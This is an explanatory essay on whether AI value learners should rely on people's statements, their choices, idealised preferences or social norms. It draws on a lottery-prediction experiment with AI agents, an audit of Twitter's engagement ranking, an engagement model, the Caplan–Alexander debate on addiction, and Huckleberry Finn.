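Someone who wants an AI system to act for them can describe what they want, or let the system infer it from their past choices. A traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover, because she didn't think to rule out long layovers. Her past bookings might show that she is willing to pay more to avoid them, or she might have chosen the more expensive flights only because her employer was paying.

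The flight example comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an experimental test of which kind of evidence helps an AI agent more.

### Predicting choices between lotteries

The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices, one using the person's first 13 choices and the other using only the instructions.

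Each participant's bonus came from a single lottery, chosen by either the participant or one of the agents, so vague instructions could cost the participant money. The instructions are therefore closer to survey answers that may influence a decision than to ordinary stated preferences. The researchers didn't tell participants that they would score the agents against participants' later choices, so participants had no reason to follow their own instructions just to make the agent look accurate.

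| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correct, given choices | Correct, given instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Designed to reveal inconsistent choices | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| All | 13 | 74% | 71% |

Past choices predicted better than instructions for every type of pair, but the overall difference was three percentage points, or less than half a question per person. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of the choices correctly, so the instructions added six points and the past choices added nine.

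An agent given a person's answers to just two hard pairs, or to two of the pairs designed to reveal inconsistency, did about as well as one given the instructions. Two easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%, probably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

Ellis and Huang got similar results when they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models have appeared since, but they may not predict people's later choices much better from 13 earlier ones. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the later choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%.

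### Why the instructions did worse

One possible reason is that people know what they want but have trouble putting it into words. To test this, the researchers had Claude write instructions for each participant, based on that person's first 13 choices. An agent given these instructions predicted 73% of the later choices, about as many as the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude also used "expected" and "value" far more often, while people more often wrote "highest" and "chance".

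Written instructions can therefore contain nearly all the useful information in the choices. But Claude wrote its instructions from those choices, so they are choice data in another form. The result doesn't show that participants would have agreed with Claude's description of them. It also depends on which model writes the instructions. Those by GPT-5.4 led to only 71% accuracy, no better than the instructions people wrote themselves.

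The researchers also found that the two agents' scores were closer when a person's instructions resembled Claude's in meaning. This is weak support, because the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in the difference between the scores.

Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two were tied for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage for people who departed from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might have to choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. According to the theory, anyone who prefers the $30 in the first case should also prefer it in the second, but many people take the $30 in the first and try for the $40 in the second.

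The experiment gave each person four opportunities to reverse their preference in this or a similar way. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who never reversed a preference. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse their preferences have more complicated ones, which are harder to describe. That may be right, but some reversals may be mistakes. A man who writes "go for the best average payoff" may sincerely want the agent to do that, even though he sometimes fails to do it himself. An agent that has seen his choices can better predict his next failure, and in the study that prediction would count as correct. The experiment can't show which kind of evidence better captures what people value, because later choice was the benchmark.

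Choices between lotteries also exclude most of the usual causes of a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Few people would expect to impress a researcher by preferring a 25% chance of $30, and the task involves no temptation to take a smaller reward sooner. According to the paper, impatience or social desirability bias would make the two kinds of evidence harder to compare, because a person's true preferences would then be unclear.

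### Choosing between the two agents

Participants also had to decide which agent should choose for them, the one given their choices or the one given their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were often wrong.

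This comparison involved about 195 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%, and people may have a slight ability to tell. Each agent made only 13 predictions, so luck must also have decided many of the individual contests. Even so, a developer could not safely let users decide which kind of evidence a system should rely on.

When a system has both kinds of evidence, its training may affect which one it follows. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions, then looked at the questions where the two had led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions on 67% of these questions and GPT-5.4 on 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to differences in the companies' post-training, but they didn't test that explanation.

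Claude's tendency to follow the instructions probably made its predictions slightly worse. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the questions, and since each question had only two options, exactly one agent was right each time they disagreed. The agent given the choices finished three points ahead overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of these cases and the other agent in 44%, because 25% × (0.56 − 0.44) = 3%. But people may want more than accuracy from an agent. Someone who wrote instructions might object if the agent ignored them, even if it correctly guessed what they would have done.

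### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Social media companies learn from people's behavior on a far larger scale. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or stay on it for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as a revealed preference and assumes that people want to see more of whatever they respond to. The inference is weaker than Samuelson's, because someone who replies to an infuriating tweet has not chosen to read it over a more pleasant one.

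*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted what this ranking gave them. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for them and hid those tweets while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

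The list of recent tweets also reflects users' choices, since they had decided whom to follow. The study therefore compares two kinds of choice: deliberate decisions about accounts and quick reactions to single tweets. In the table below, a positive number means the measure was higher for the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected.

| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
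| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm selected by learning from their behavior. It failed only on politics, where it selected much angrier tweets and users wanted them less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with tweets in chronological order, but that measure alone would not have revealed the problem with political tweets.

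Milli and colleagues made a third timeline from the same tweets to see what a system based on statements would do. They scored each tweet 1 if the user said they wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and fewer of them attacked political opponents.

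However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's opponents. Attacks on the user's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A platform that ranked tweets this way might please its users but leave them knowing less about what their opponents think.

Social desirability bias, the wish to make a good impression on the researchers, probably doesn't explain much of why participants rejected angry tweets. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too. It seems more likely that many of them really do like to see the other side criticized.

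People may feel differently about other kinds of group loyalty. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Perhaps people reject a bias towards their own race or religion when they think about it, but endorse a bias towards their own party.

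The researchers also tried using hostility to break ties. When a user had given several tweets the same score, the researchers favored the ones that didn't attack political opponents. This greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets without increasing the share from the user's own side. The tie-breaker never overrode a user's answers, but it was the researchers who chose to favor civility, not the users.

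The third timeline had only about 20 tweets to draw on, and Twitter's algorithm had selected half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more such tweets. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

The lasting effects of such rankings are uncertain. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Those experiments could not measure how a ranking changes what people write. If authors have learned that anger gets attention, tweets shown in chronological order will be angrier too, and the audit will have underestimated the algorithm's effect.

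### A user with two selves

A company that ranks posts by engagement may want people to stay longer and see more advertisements. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that ranking by engagement can also fail users when the company cares only about their welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

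Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and viewing posts one after another. Until the reflective self has had enough, each post is worth v to it on average. Every post takes time that would otherwise have been worth W. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. With probability p, a post also appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next post whether or not the reflective self has had enough. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness".

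The average number of posts viewed (T) and the average net benefit to the reflective self (S) are then

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the user wanted and the second covers the posts viewed after those. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the session will go, so the user stays away if S would be negative.

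Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants five posts, and each brings a net benefit of 1. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish. In the last column, v = 2 + 0.8p, so more moreish posts are also more valuable.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit | Net benefit if moreish posts are also better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
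| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 3/4, the user views eight posts instead of five but benefits less than half as much. The company sees only that the user stays longer. It would see the same increase if it had made the posts rewarding enough that the user wanted eight (q = 0.875 with p = 0), but the net benefit would then be 8 instead of 2.

In the last row, the user would view 14 posts at a net loss, so they quit. If a company kept making its posts more moreish, use would rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero. If only moreishness changes, use peaks exactly where the user's net benefit reaches zero.

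The last column shows that the user does best when p is 1/2, even though they then view one more post than they wanted. The company therefore shouldn't make its posts as dull as possible. Minimizing the time people regret would also be the wrong goal, since someone who never opens the app has no time on it to regret.

More use can mean less benefit even without weakness of will. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have been enough. For a user with no impulsive self, eight videos worth 1.5 each give a net benefit of 4, less than the 5 from five videos worth 2 each. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement works almost perfectly if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

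A company could use a small survey to find out which situation it is in. If users say they want to view five posts but view eight, the three extra posts mean that p/(1 − p) = 3, so p is 3/4. The company could then rely less on engagement for that type of content. It would not need survey answers about every post, which would be far harder to collect than clicks.

In the model, the reflective self always decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive self controls part of the time spent there, so how often people return is better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. Real users may be less far-sighted than those in the model, though. Someone who expects to look at five posts every evening could keep returning and keep viewing 14.

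The model shows that more use can mean less benefit, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation can't supply normative assumptions of this kind. An observer who sided with the impulsive self would see the same eight posts as time well spent.

### How the yardsticks shaped the results

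Ellis and Huang judged their agents against people's later choices, and people's earlier choices were a better guide to these than their instructions. Good instructions could have done as well, but the agent given the choices earned credit for predicting people's errors. In the Twitter study, the timeline based on users' answers was bound to do best when users were asked which tweets they wanted, because the researchers had built it from answers to that question. Its effects on anger and partisanship are more informative because the method didn't guarantee them.

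The studies might have favored the opposite kind of evidence if they had measured success differently. If the Twitter study had tested how well a system predicted a user's next reply, past engagement would probably have been a better guide than the user's stated preferences. Correctly predicting an angry reply would have counted as a success. In the lottery experiment, the researchers could have shown participants the questions on which the two agents disagreed and asked which choice they wanted made for them. Some of the people who had reversed their preferences might have picked the choice that matched their instructions.

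None of the three studies measured reflective approval, which is what people would endorse after careful thought. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the reflective self knows what is good for the user. Milli and colleagues asked for an opinion on about 20 tweets in one sitting, which is more deliberate than clicking but leaves little time to reconsider. A user who says yes to a tweet attacking the other party might answer differently after reading such tweets for a week, or after learning that the ranking hides most of what the other party writes.

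## Whether a value learner should target statements, choices or something else

In the lottery and Twitter experiments, researchers judged systems by a standard they had chosen, such as a person's next choice. Anyone who builds a value learner must also choose a standard. The system's **target** is what it tries to satisfy when it acts, which can differ from the evidence it learns from. A doctor learns from what a patient says, but the doctor's target is the patient's health. Similarly, a system could learn from what people write and do but aim at something that neither fully shows.

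### The case for choices

People give something up when they choose, which they usually don't have to do when they make a statement. In the typical experiment with real money, people said they would pay 35% to 40% more than they did pay. Choices also reflect preferences that people can't put into words. A cook may be unable to say how much salt she likes, but she stops pouring at the right point. Choices are harder to fake as well, at least for long, because someone who only pretended to love opera would have to keep going to performances.

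In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) takes this view further than most by applying it to addiction and mental illness. He starts from consumer theory, which explains what people do by their preferences (what they want) and their constraints (what they can do). Flu is mainly a constraint, because it reduces what the body can do. Alcoholism, on this account, is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over things such as a career or a stable family.

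To tell the two apart, Caplan asks whether a change in incentives alone would change the behavior, and calls this the gun-to-the-head test. In Econlib's example, a diabetic could not normalize their insulin at gunpoint, but an overeater could put down the doughnut. Drinkers and drug users often respond to much milder incentives. Caplan cites research showing that people use less of a hard drug when its price rises, and that many heavy users will stop for a moderate payment.

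Caplan also doubts that drinkers who express regret always mean it, since expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he compares such talk to "I can't come to your party", which people say when they don't want to come. They are avoiding an ugly truth without checking their words for accuracy, rather than constructing an elaborate lie.

The case for learning from choices is strongest when the speaker has a motive to misdescribe himself and an observer can change the incentives to see what happens. Respecting choices also protects people whose preferences others find strange. The economist Deirdre McCloskey was briefly hospitalized twice against her will because psychiatrists did not understand why she wanted to become a woman. A value learner that treated every unusual choice as a mistake could do similar harm to many more people.

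### Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has argued with Caplan about this since 2015. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, points out that many physical illnesses fail the gun-to-the-head test too. When he had shingles he scratched himself constantly, but he would have stopped at gunpoint, so by that test his illness was just a new preference for scratching. A woman with a migraine would leave her dark bedroom for a loud party if her life depended on it. A value learner with data only on her behavior might infer that she likes the dark, and help her keep the room dark instead of treating the migraine.

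The line between preferences and constraints is also blurred. Alexander, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, imagines a runner who normally stops after 5 km. When a demon threatens him, he keeps going to 7.1 km but collapses before 7.2 km. By Caplan's test, a preference normally keeps him from running between 5 km and 7.1 km and a constraint keeps him from running any further, although the same exhaustion holds him back throughout.

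Alexander's most telling example for a value learner is a recovering alcoholic in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. The man goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one very bad day, and is then desperately ashamed. If he simply loved drink, it would be absurd for him to give up more than 450 evenings to meetings just to make false regret convincing. Each meeting was a choice, so his choices support his words far more often than they contradict them. A value learner that follows choices therefore still needs a way to decide which choices to follow.

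Caplan replies that inner conflict is common and doesn't prove that anyone is ill. He may be right, but a value learner has to know which side of the conflict to help. In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan agrees that many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving. He calls this wish a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, but insists that the craving is still the drinker's own preference. Alexander calls the preferences that people endorse "goals" and the ones they would rather not have "urges". He thinks people act on whichever motive is strongest at the time, and illustrates this with invented numbers for a man who wants to stay sober for his family.

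| Situation | Strength of goal (sobriety) | Strength of urge (drinking) | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| Takes medication and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| Also sees a therapist, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| Also stakes $20,000 on staying sober and studies self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| A friend dies and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

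An observer who recorded only the last column would conclude that the man usually prefers drinking, even though he endorses sobriety in every row. A gun to his head would give him a much stronger reason to stay sober. If he then stayed sober, that would prove that he can stop, but not that he is doing what he wants on an ordinary evening.

Caplan has a good reply, which is to look for choices that express the goal. He argues that if many people had a divided self, stickK.com, a site where people stake money on keeping their resolutions, would be a technology giant, but it has remained tiny. However, people who underestimate their future temptations see no need for such a contract, and people who know their weakness may expect to lose the money. People can also act on a goal in other ways, such as seeing a psychiatrist. Alexander says that about 95% of people who see one outside a hospital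 go by choice.

Alexander acknowledges that siding with people's goals against their urges can also go wrong. A gay man in a strict religious community may wish he were straight, and someone of normal weight may wish to be as thin as a supermodel. A system that always helped people pursue their goals would help the second person starve. People sometimes endorse a goal because others have shamed them into it, so the system needs to check their endorsements too.

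### The case for statements

A record of purchases doesn't show which ones the buyer regrets. When people regret something they did, they usually express it in words, so a system that learned only from what they did would help them repeat actions they regret.

Statements can also describe a way of life that nobody has yet achieved. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while he owned slaves, and abolitionists later quoted his sentence against slavery. A machine that had learned from his conduct would not have helped them. Similarly, someone who writes that she wants to be more patient with her children is trying to change the behavior that such a machine would learn from.

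However, stating a value is easier than acting on it, and people often write for an audience. A sentence about equality or patience may express an ideal the writer would make sacrifices for, or one the writer only wants credit for holding.

### A smoker, an employer and Huckleberry Finn

The two simple rules, to follow statements or to follow choices, give opposite results in each of these cases.

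| Person | If the system follows statements | If the system follows choices |
|---|---|---|
| A smoker who says he wants to quit | Helps him quit | Orders more cigarettes |
| An employer who professes fairness but discriminates | Treats applicants alike | Rejects black applicants |
| Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is wrong to help a slave escape | Turns his friend in | Hides his friend |

The case for targeting statements is easiest to make for the smoker who says he wants to quit. Even Caplan allowed in 2006 that a model of a divided self might fit a moderate user who says this, though he later made clear that he doesn't embrace such models. The system can check the smoker's statement by looking at whether he has bought nicotine patches or asked his wife to hide his lighter. But knowing that he wants to quit doesn't tell the system what kind of help he wants. He may welcome reminders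 and still be angry if the system cancels his cigarette order, so the system would have to ask him.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) observes that public health experts already regard preferences for smoking as products of addiction, misinformation and people's surroundings, and therefore as legitimate targets for intervention. A system that applied this reasoning to a man who smokes and says he is happy to would be following neither his statements nor his choices, so it would need some other justification, such as his health.

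In a 2005 paper, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian documented employers like the one in the table. In a survey, Milwaukee employers said they were about as willing to hire a black applicant with a drug conviction as a white one. But when trained testers had earlier applied to the same group of employers with that record, 17% of the white testers' applications led to a callback, compared with 5% of the black testers'.

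A hiring system that learned from these choices would go on rejecting black applicants. One that learned from the survey would treat them fairly, even though the survey answers badly misdescribe how the employers hire. Fair treatment would be right even if every employer had lied, because the applicants' claim to it doesn't depend on the employers' sincerity. If an employer openly preferred white applicants, his stated and revealed preferences would match, and a system that served them would still discriminate. The employers' values, however accurately the system learns them, are therefore the wrong basis for deciding how to treat applicants.

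In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery when his conscience starts to trouble him. He believes, as his neighbors do, that he is robbing Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, fails, and says "He's white". He then condemns himself as too weak to do right.

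Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads this as sympathy overcoming bad morality. All the reasons Huck can think of favor turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. In Alexander's terms, turning Jim in is Huck's goal and protecting him is an urge, so applying the rule that helps the alcoholic would send Jim back to slavery.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit than this. In *Moral Worth*, she argues that his time on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts it that way. On her reading, he acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. She sees him as the opposite of people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches. If she is right, Huck's choice reveals a value he holds but can't state, which is what advocates of revealed preference hope to find.

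The rest of the novel makes this harder to believe. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the final chapters, where Jim is a prisoner and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer spends three weeks turning his rescue into a game. The boys fill Jim's cabin with rats and snakes, and he badly damages his teeth on a piece of brass candlestick they hid in his food. Huck goes along with this and shows no concern for him. Even on the river, when Jim talks of freeing his children, Huck sympathizes with the stranger who owns them. A value learner that had seen only Huck's lie to the slave hunters would greatly overestimate how much he cared about Jim, and even more how much he cared about other slaves.

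Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome wrongful moral assumptions, because their sympathies may follow those assumptions. Bennett's position is closer to this than it first appears. He thinks people should revise their principles in the light of their sympathies, but he also wants them to have principles to rely on when their sympathies fail, and he refuses to give sympathy "a blank cheque".

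Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told his generals that mass murder was a hard duty, and he carried it out. His words and conduct agreed, so a value learner looking for a stated–revealed gap would have found nothing wrong. He did show signs of inner conflict. He called the killing a great burden, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. When people's words and actions agree, a system can become confident about their values, but those values may still be unsafe to act on.

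### Treating both as evidence

The methods that researchers have proposed for working out a person's values fall into four broad classes:

- Methods that rely on choices, and assume that people are roughly rational.
- Methods that rely on the values people state.
- Methods that rely on emotions, such as regret, surprise and joy.
- Methods that construct the person's values through a set procedure, such as asking what they would want after long reflection.

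In everyday life these methods mostly agree. Someone who burns her hand on a stove regrets it, says she doesn't want to do it again, and is careful not to. The methods disagree in unusual situations, and a powerful AI system might create many of these, including good ones such as a world without poverty. They also fail in some ordinary situations. Several Chicago White Sox players took money to lose the 1919 World Series, so an observer who assumed that they wanted to win would have misjudged either their aims or their skill. People pay to feel fear at horror films. Huck notices that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, so we can't tell from his regret which act he preferred.

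Combining several methods that fail in different ways should give better results than relying on one. But when the methods disagree, someone still has to decide which has failed, and that requires some idea of what they were all supposed to measure.

In 2008 the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian proposed that this should be a person's normative preferences, meaning the ones that represent the person's actual interests. They listed five conditions under which choices are likely to be a poor guide to these:

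- The person chose passively, for example by staying in the pension plan an employer had picked.
- The options were complex.
- The person had little experience of such choices.
- Someone with a product to sell had influenced the decision.
- The costs and benefits came at different times.

Buying cigarettes meets at least the last of these conditions, since the pleasure comes now and the illness comes decades later. The economists suggested giving more weight to choices people make when they have to decide actively, after a lot of practice, or with good information, and to what people report about their own preferences. A developer could follow this advice, but it assumes that an outsider can recognize a mistake. A worker who stays in the default pension plan may be putting off the paperwork, or may sensibly trust the employer's judgment. Li (2026) cites the same economists in *Beyond Preference-based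 Value-alignment* and adds that a choice may fail to match one of a person's values because the person was trading that value off against another, which isn't a mistake.

In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan took a more mathematical approach. They extended the standard model of noisy choice to everything a person does to guide a machine, such as showing it how to do a task, picking the better of two results, giving an instruction or switching it off. They assumed that a single reward function underlies all of this behaviour. The model treats each word or act as a choice of the course of events it points to, so saying "I want to quit" counts as choosing a life without cigarettes, while buying a packet counts as choosing a life with them. The system can combine statements and purchases in one calculation, using a different value of β, the model's measure of reliability, for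 each.

Suppose it starts out equally ready to believe that quitting is better for the smoker by one unit of reward or worse by one unit. After m statements that he wants to quit and n purchases of cigarettes, the odds that quitting is better are

exp(β_s·m − β_c·n)

Let β_s be 3 for statements and β_c be 0.5 for purchases, so that the system weights a statement much more heavily than a purchase. The smoker says once that he wants to quit, but buys a packet every day.

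| Purchases | Probability that quitting is better for him |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0006% |

Within a month the system assigns a probability close to 1 to his being better off smoking, because it counts his thirty purchases as separate pieces of evidence when a single addiction explains them all. The method works well if errors are random and independent, and if the system has accurate information about how reliable each kind of behavior is and what else the person could have said or done. Developers could add a list of known biases to the model, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that any important bias missing from the list could lead to wrong inferences.

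Jeon and colleagues also have to assume that a single reward function underlies everything the person says and does. This seems reasonable for someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher, but much less clearly so for Huck, whose words and acts on the river may come from two sets of values he has never reconciled.

### What people would want after reflection

A value learner could also target **idealised preferences**, which are what a person would prefer if better informed and after careful reflection. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behavior from their "true" preferences. He defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making a choice. He excluded antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, from his account of what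 society should promote.

Harsanyi's definition deals well with mistakes of fact. A father who refuses a vaccine for his daughter because he believes it is dangerous would accept it if he knew it was safe, so his true preference is for the vaccine. The definition also works for the smoker, who presumably wants to quit when he is calm and thinking about the years ahead. But it may not exclude the openly prejudiced employer's preference, since he might know all the facts about his applicants and still dislike some of them. To exclude it, Harsanyi had to add a moral judgment about which preferences count.

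In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called **coherent extrapolated volition**. A powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal appeals to anyone who worries about Huck's Missouri, because it doesn't lock in the morality of the people who build the system.

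The main objection to targeting idealised preferences is that the same person could reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. Suppose a reader's view on a moral question is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they read two books, one whose position is 1 and one whose position is 0. The reader moves halfway towards any book whose position is no more than 0.5 away from their own, and dismisses anything further away as absurd. If they start with the book at 1, they move to 0.75 and then dismiss the other book. If they start with the book at 0, they end at 0.25. They have the same information either way, and the definition of an idealised preference doesn't specify which order is correct.

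Real people show some of the same tendencies. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to like an option more after they have chosen it, particularly when their first preference was weak. People also judge the same medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Whoever designed a simulation of someone would have to choose the order and wording of the questions it was asked.

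Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee a good result either. Bennett describes the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who argued at length that God is right to torture sinners forever because an offense against an infinitely excellent being deserves an infinite punishment. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism after what he saw there. More study might have made Edwards surer of his doctrine, and reading alone might never have changed Owen's mind as the gas attacks did. Anyone designing a procedure for idealising people's preferences therefore has to decide how much argument and how much experience to give them.

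Defenders of such procedures reply that the idealised people could notice and guard against these dangers, since they would be wiser than we are. This helps only if they are still good judges when the problem arises, because someone whose values have already drifted will probably approve of the drift.

Reflection can still be useful evidence despite this objection. A value learner could ask someone the same question on different days, with the arguments in a different order, and after some relevant experience. An answer that stayed the same would deserve more weight than a first reaction. If the answers varied, the learner would have reason to avoid actions that are hard to reverse.

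### Norms in place of preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers think preferences of any kind are the wrong target. In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Iason Gabriel set out six things an AI system could align with. The traveler's request for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington shows how they differ.

| Target | What the system might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Book the cheapest flight, with a very long layover |
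| Intentions | Book a cheap flight with a bearable layover |
| Revealed preferences | Book the kind of flight she usually takes |
| Informed preferences | Book what she would choose if she knew how tired each flight would make her |
| Interests | Suggest a video call, if the trip would harm her health |
| Values | Also consider the effect of the flight on other people |

Gabriel found problems with each of the first five. For example, instructions can be badly worded, and satisfying a person's preferences may harm others. He favored fair principles that people could endorse despite different moral beliefs.

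Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, as people expect a teacher or a judge to do. They argue that preferences can't guide a system with a broad range of tasks because preferences change over time and between settings. A general-purpose assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and a more specialized system should meet the standards of its task. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. In Li's example from healthcare, an average of nurses' and physicians' preferences would suit neither job, because nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment.

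This is still a minority approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

If norms are the target, much of the evidence against public statements no longer counts against them. Social desirability bias pulls what people say towards what their society approves of, so a public statement is poor evidence of the speaker's private values but good evidence of the society's norms. When the Milwaukee employers told a survey that race made little difference to them, they misdescribed their hiring but correctly described the standard that others would hold them to. A hiring system needs to know that standard. A large collection of text contains many such statements, along with complaints about people who broke the rules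 and the excuses those people gave.

However, people sometimes profess a norm that nobody wants enforced. Most drivers would agree in public that everyone should obey the speed limit, but many would be annoyed by a taxi that never exceeded it. Conduct helps here by showing how strictly people apply a rule and which exceptions they accept. It can also mislead, since the employers' conduct might suggest that fairness in hiring is another rule with generous exceptions. To tell the two cases apart, a system would have to ask the people affected when someone breaks the rule, because the rejected applicants have a complaint that the other motorists may not.

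Powerful people can also impose a norm on everyone else. People under authoritarian governments overstate their support for the government, and most young husbands surveyed in Riyadh privately accepted women working outside the home but underestimated how many of their neighbors did. In both cases, the norm people appear to share differs from the one they would agree to if they could speak freely. Li reports a related worry that systems could adopt norms that arise from manipulation, addiction or unequal power, and describes a proposal to accept a value only if there is some justification for it. That would filter out norms that nobody can defend, but not the ones that Edwards could justify.

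Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the norms of Huck's Missouri fail their test, because Jim had a stake in slavery and never agreed to it. This is a good answer, but it means that existing text alone can't establish which norms pass. In 1847 Missouri banned schools that taught black people to read, so the people with most reason to object wrote very little of what survives. Frederick Douglass published an account of his life in slavery in 1845, but a system that weighed norms by how often writers stated them would have given his book almost no weight.
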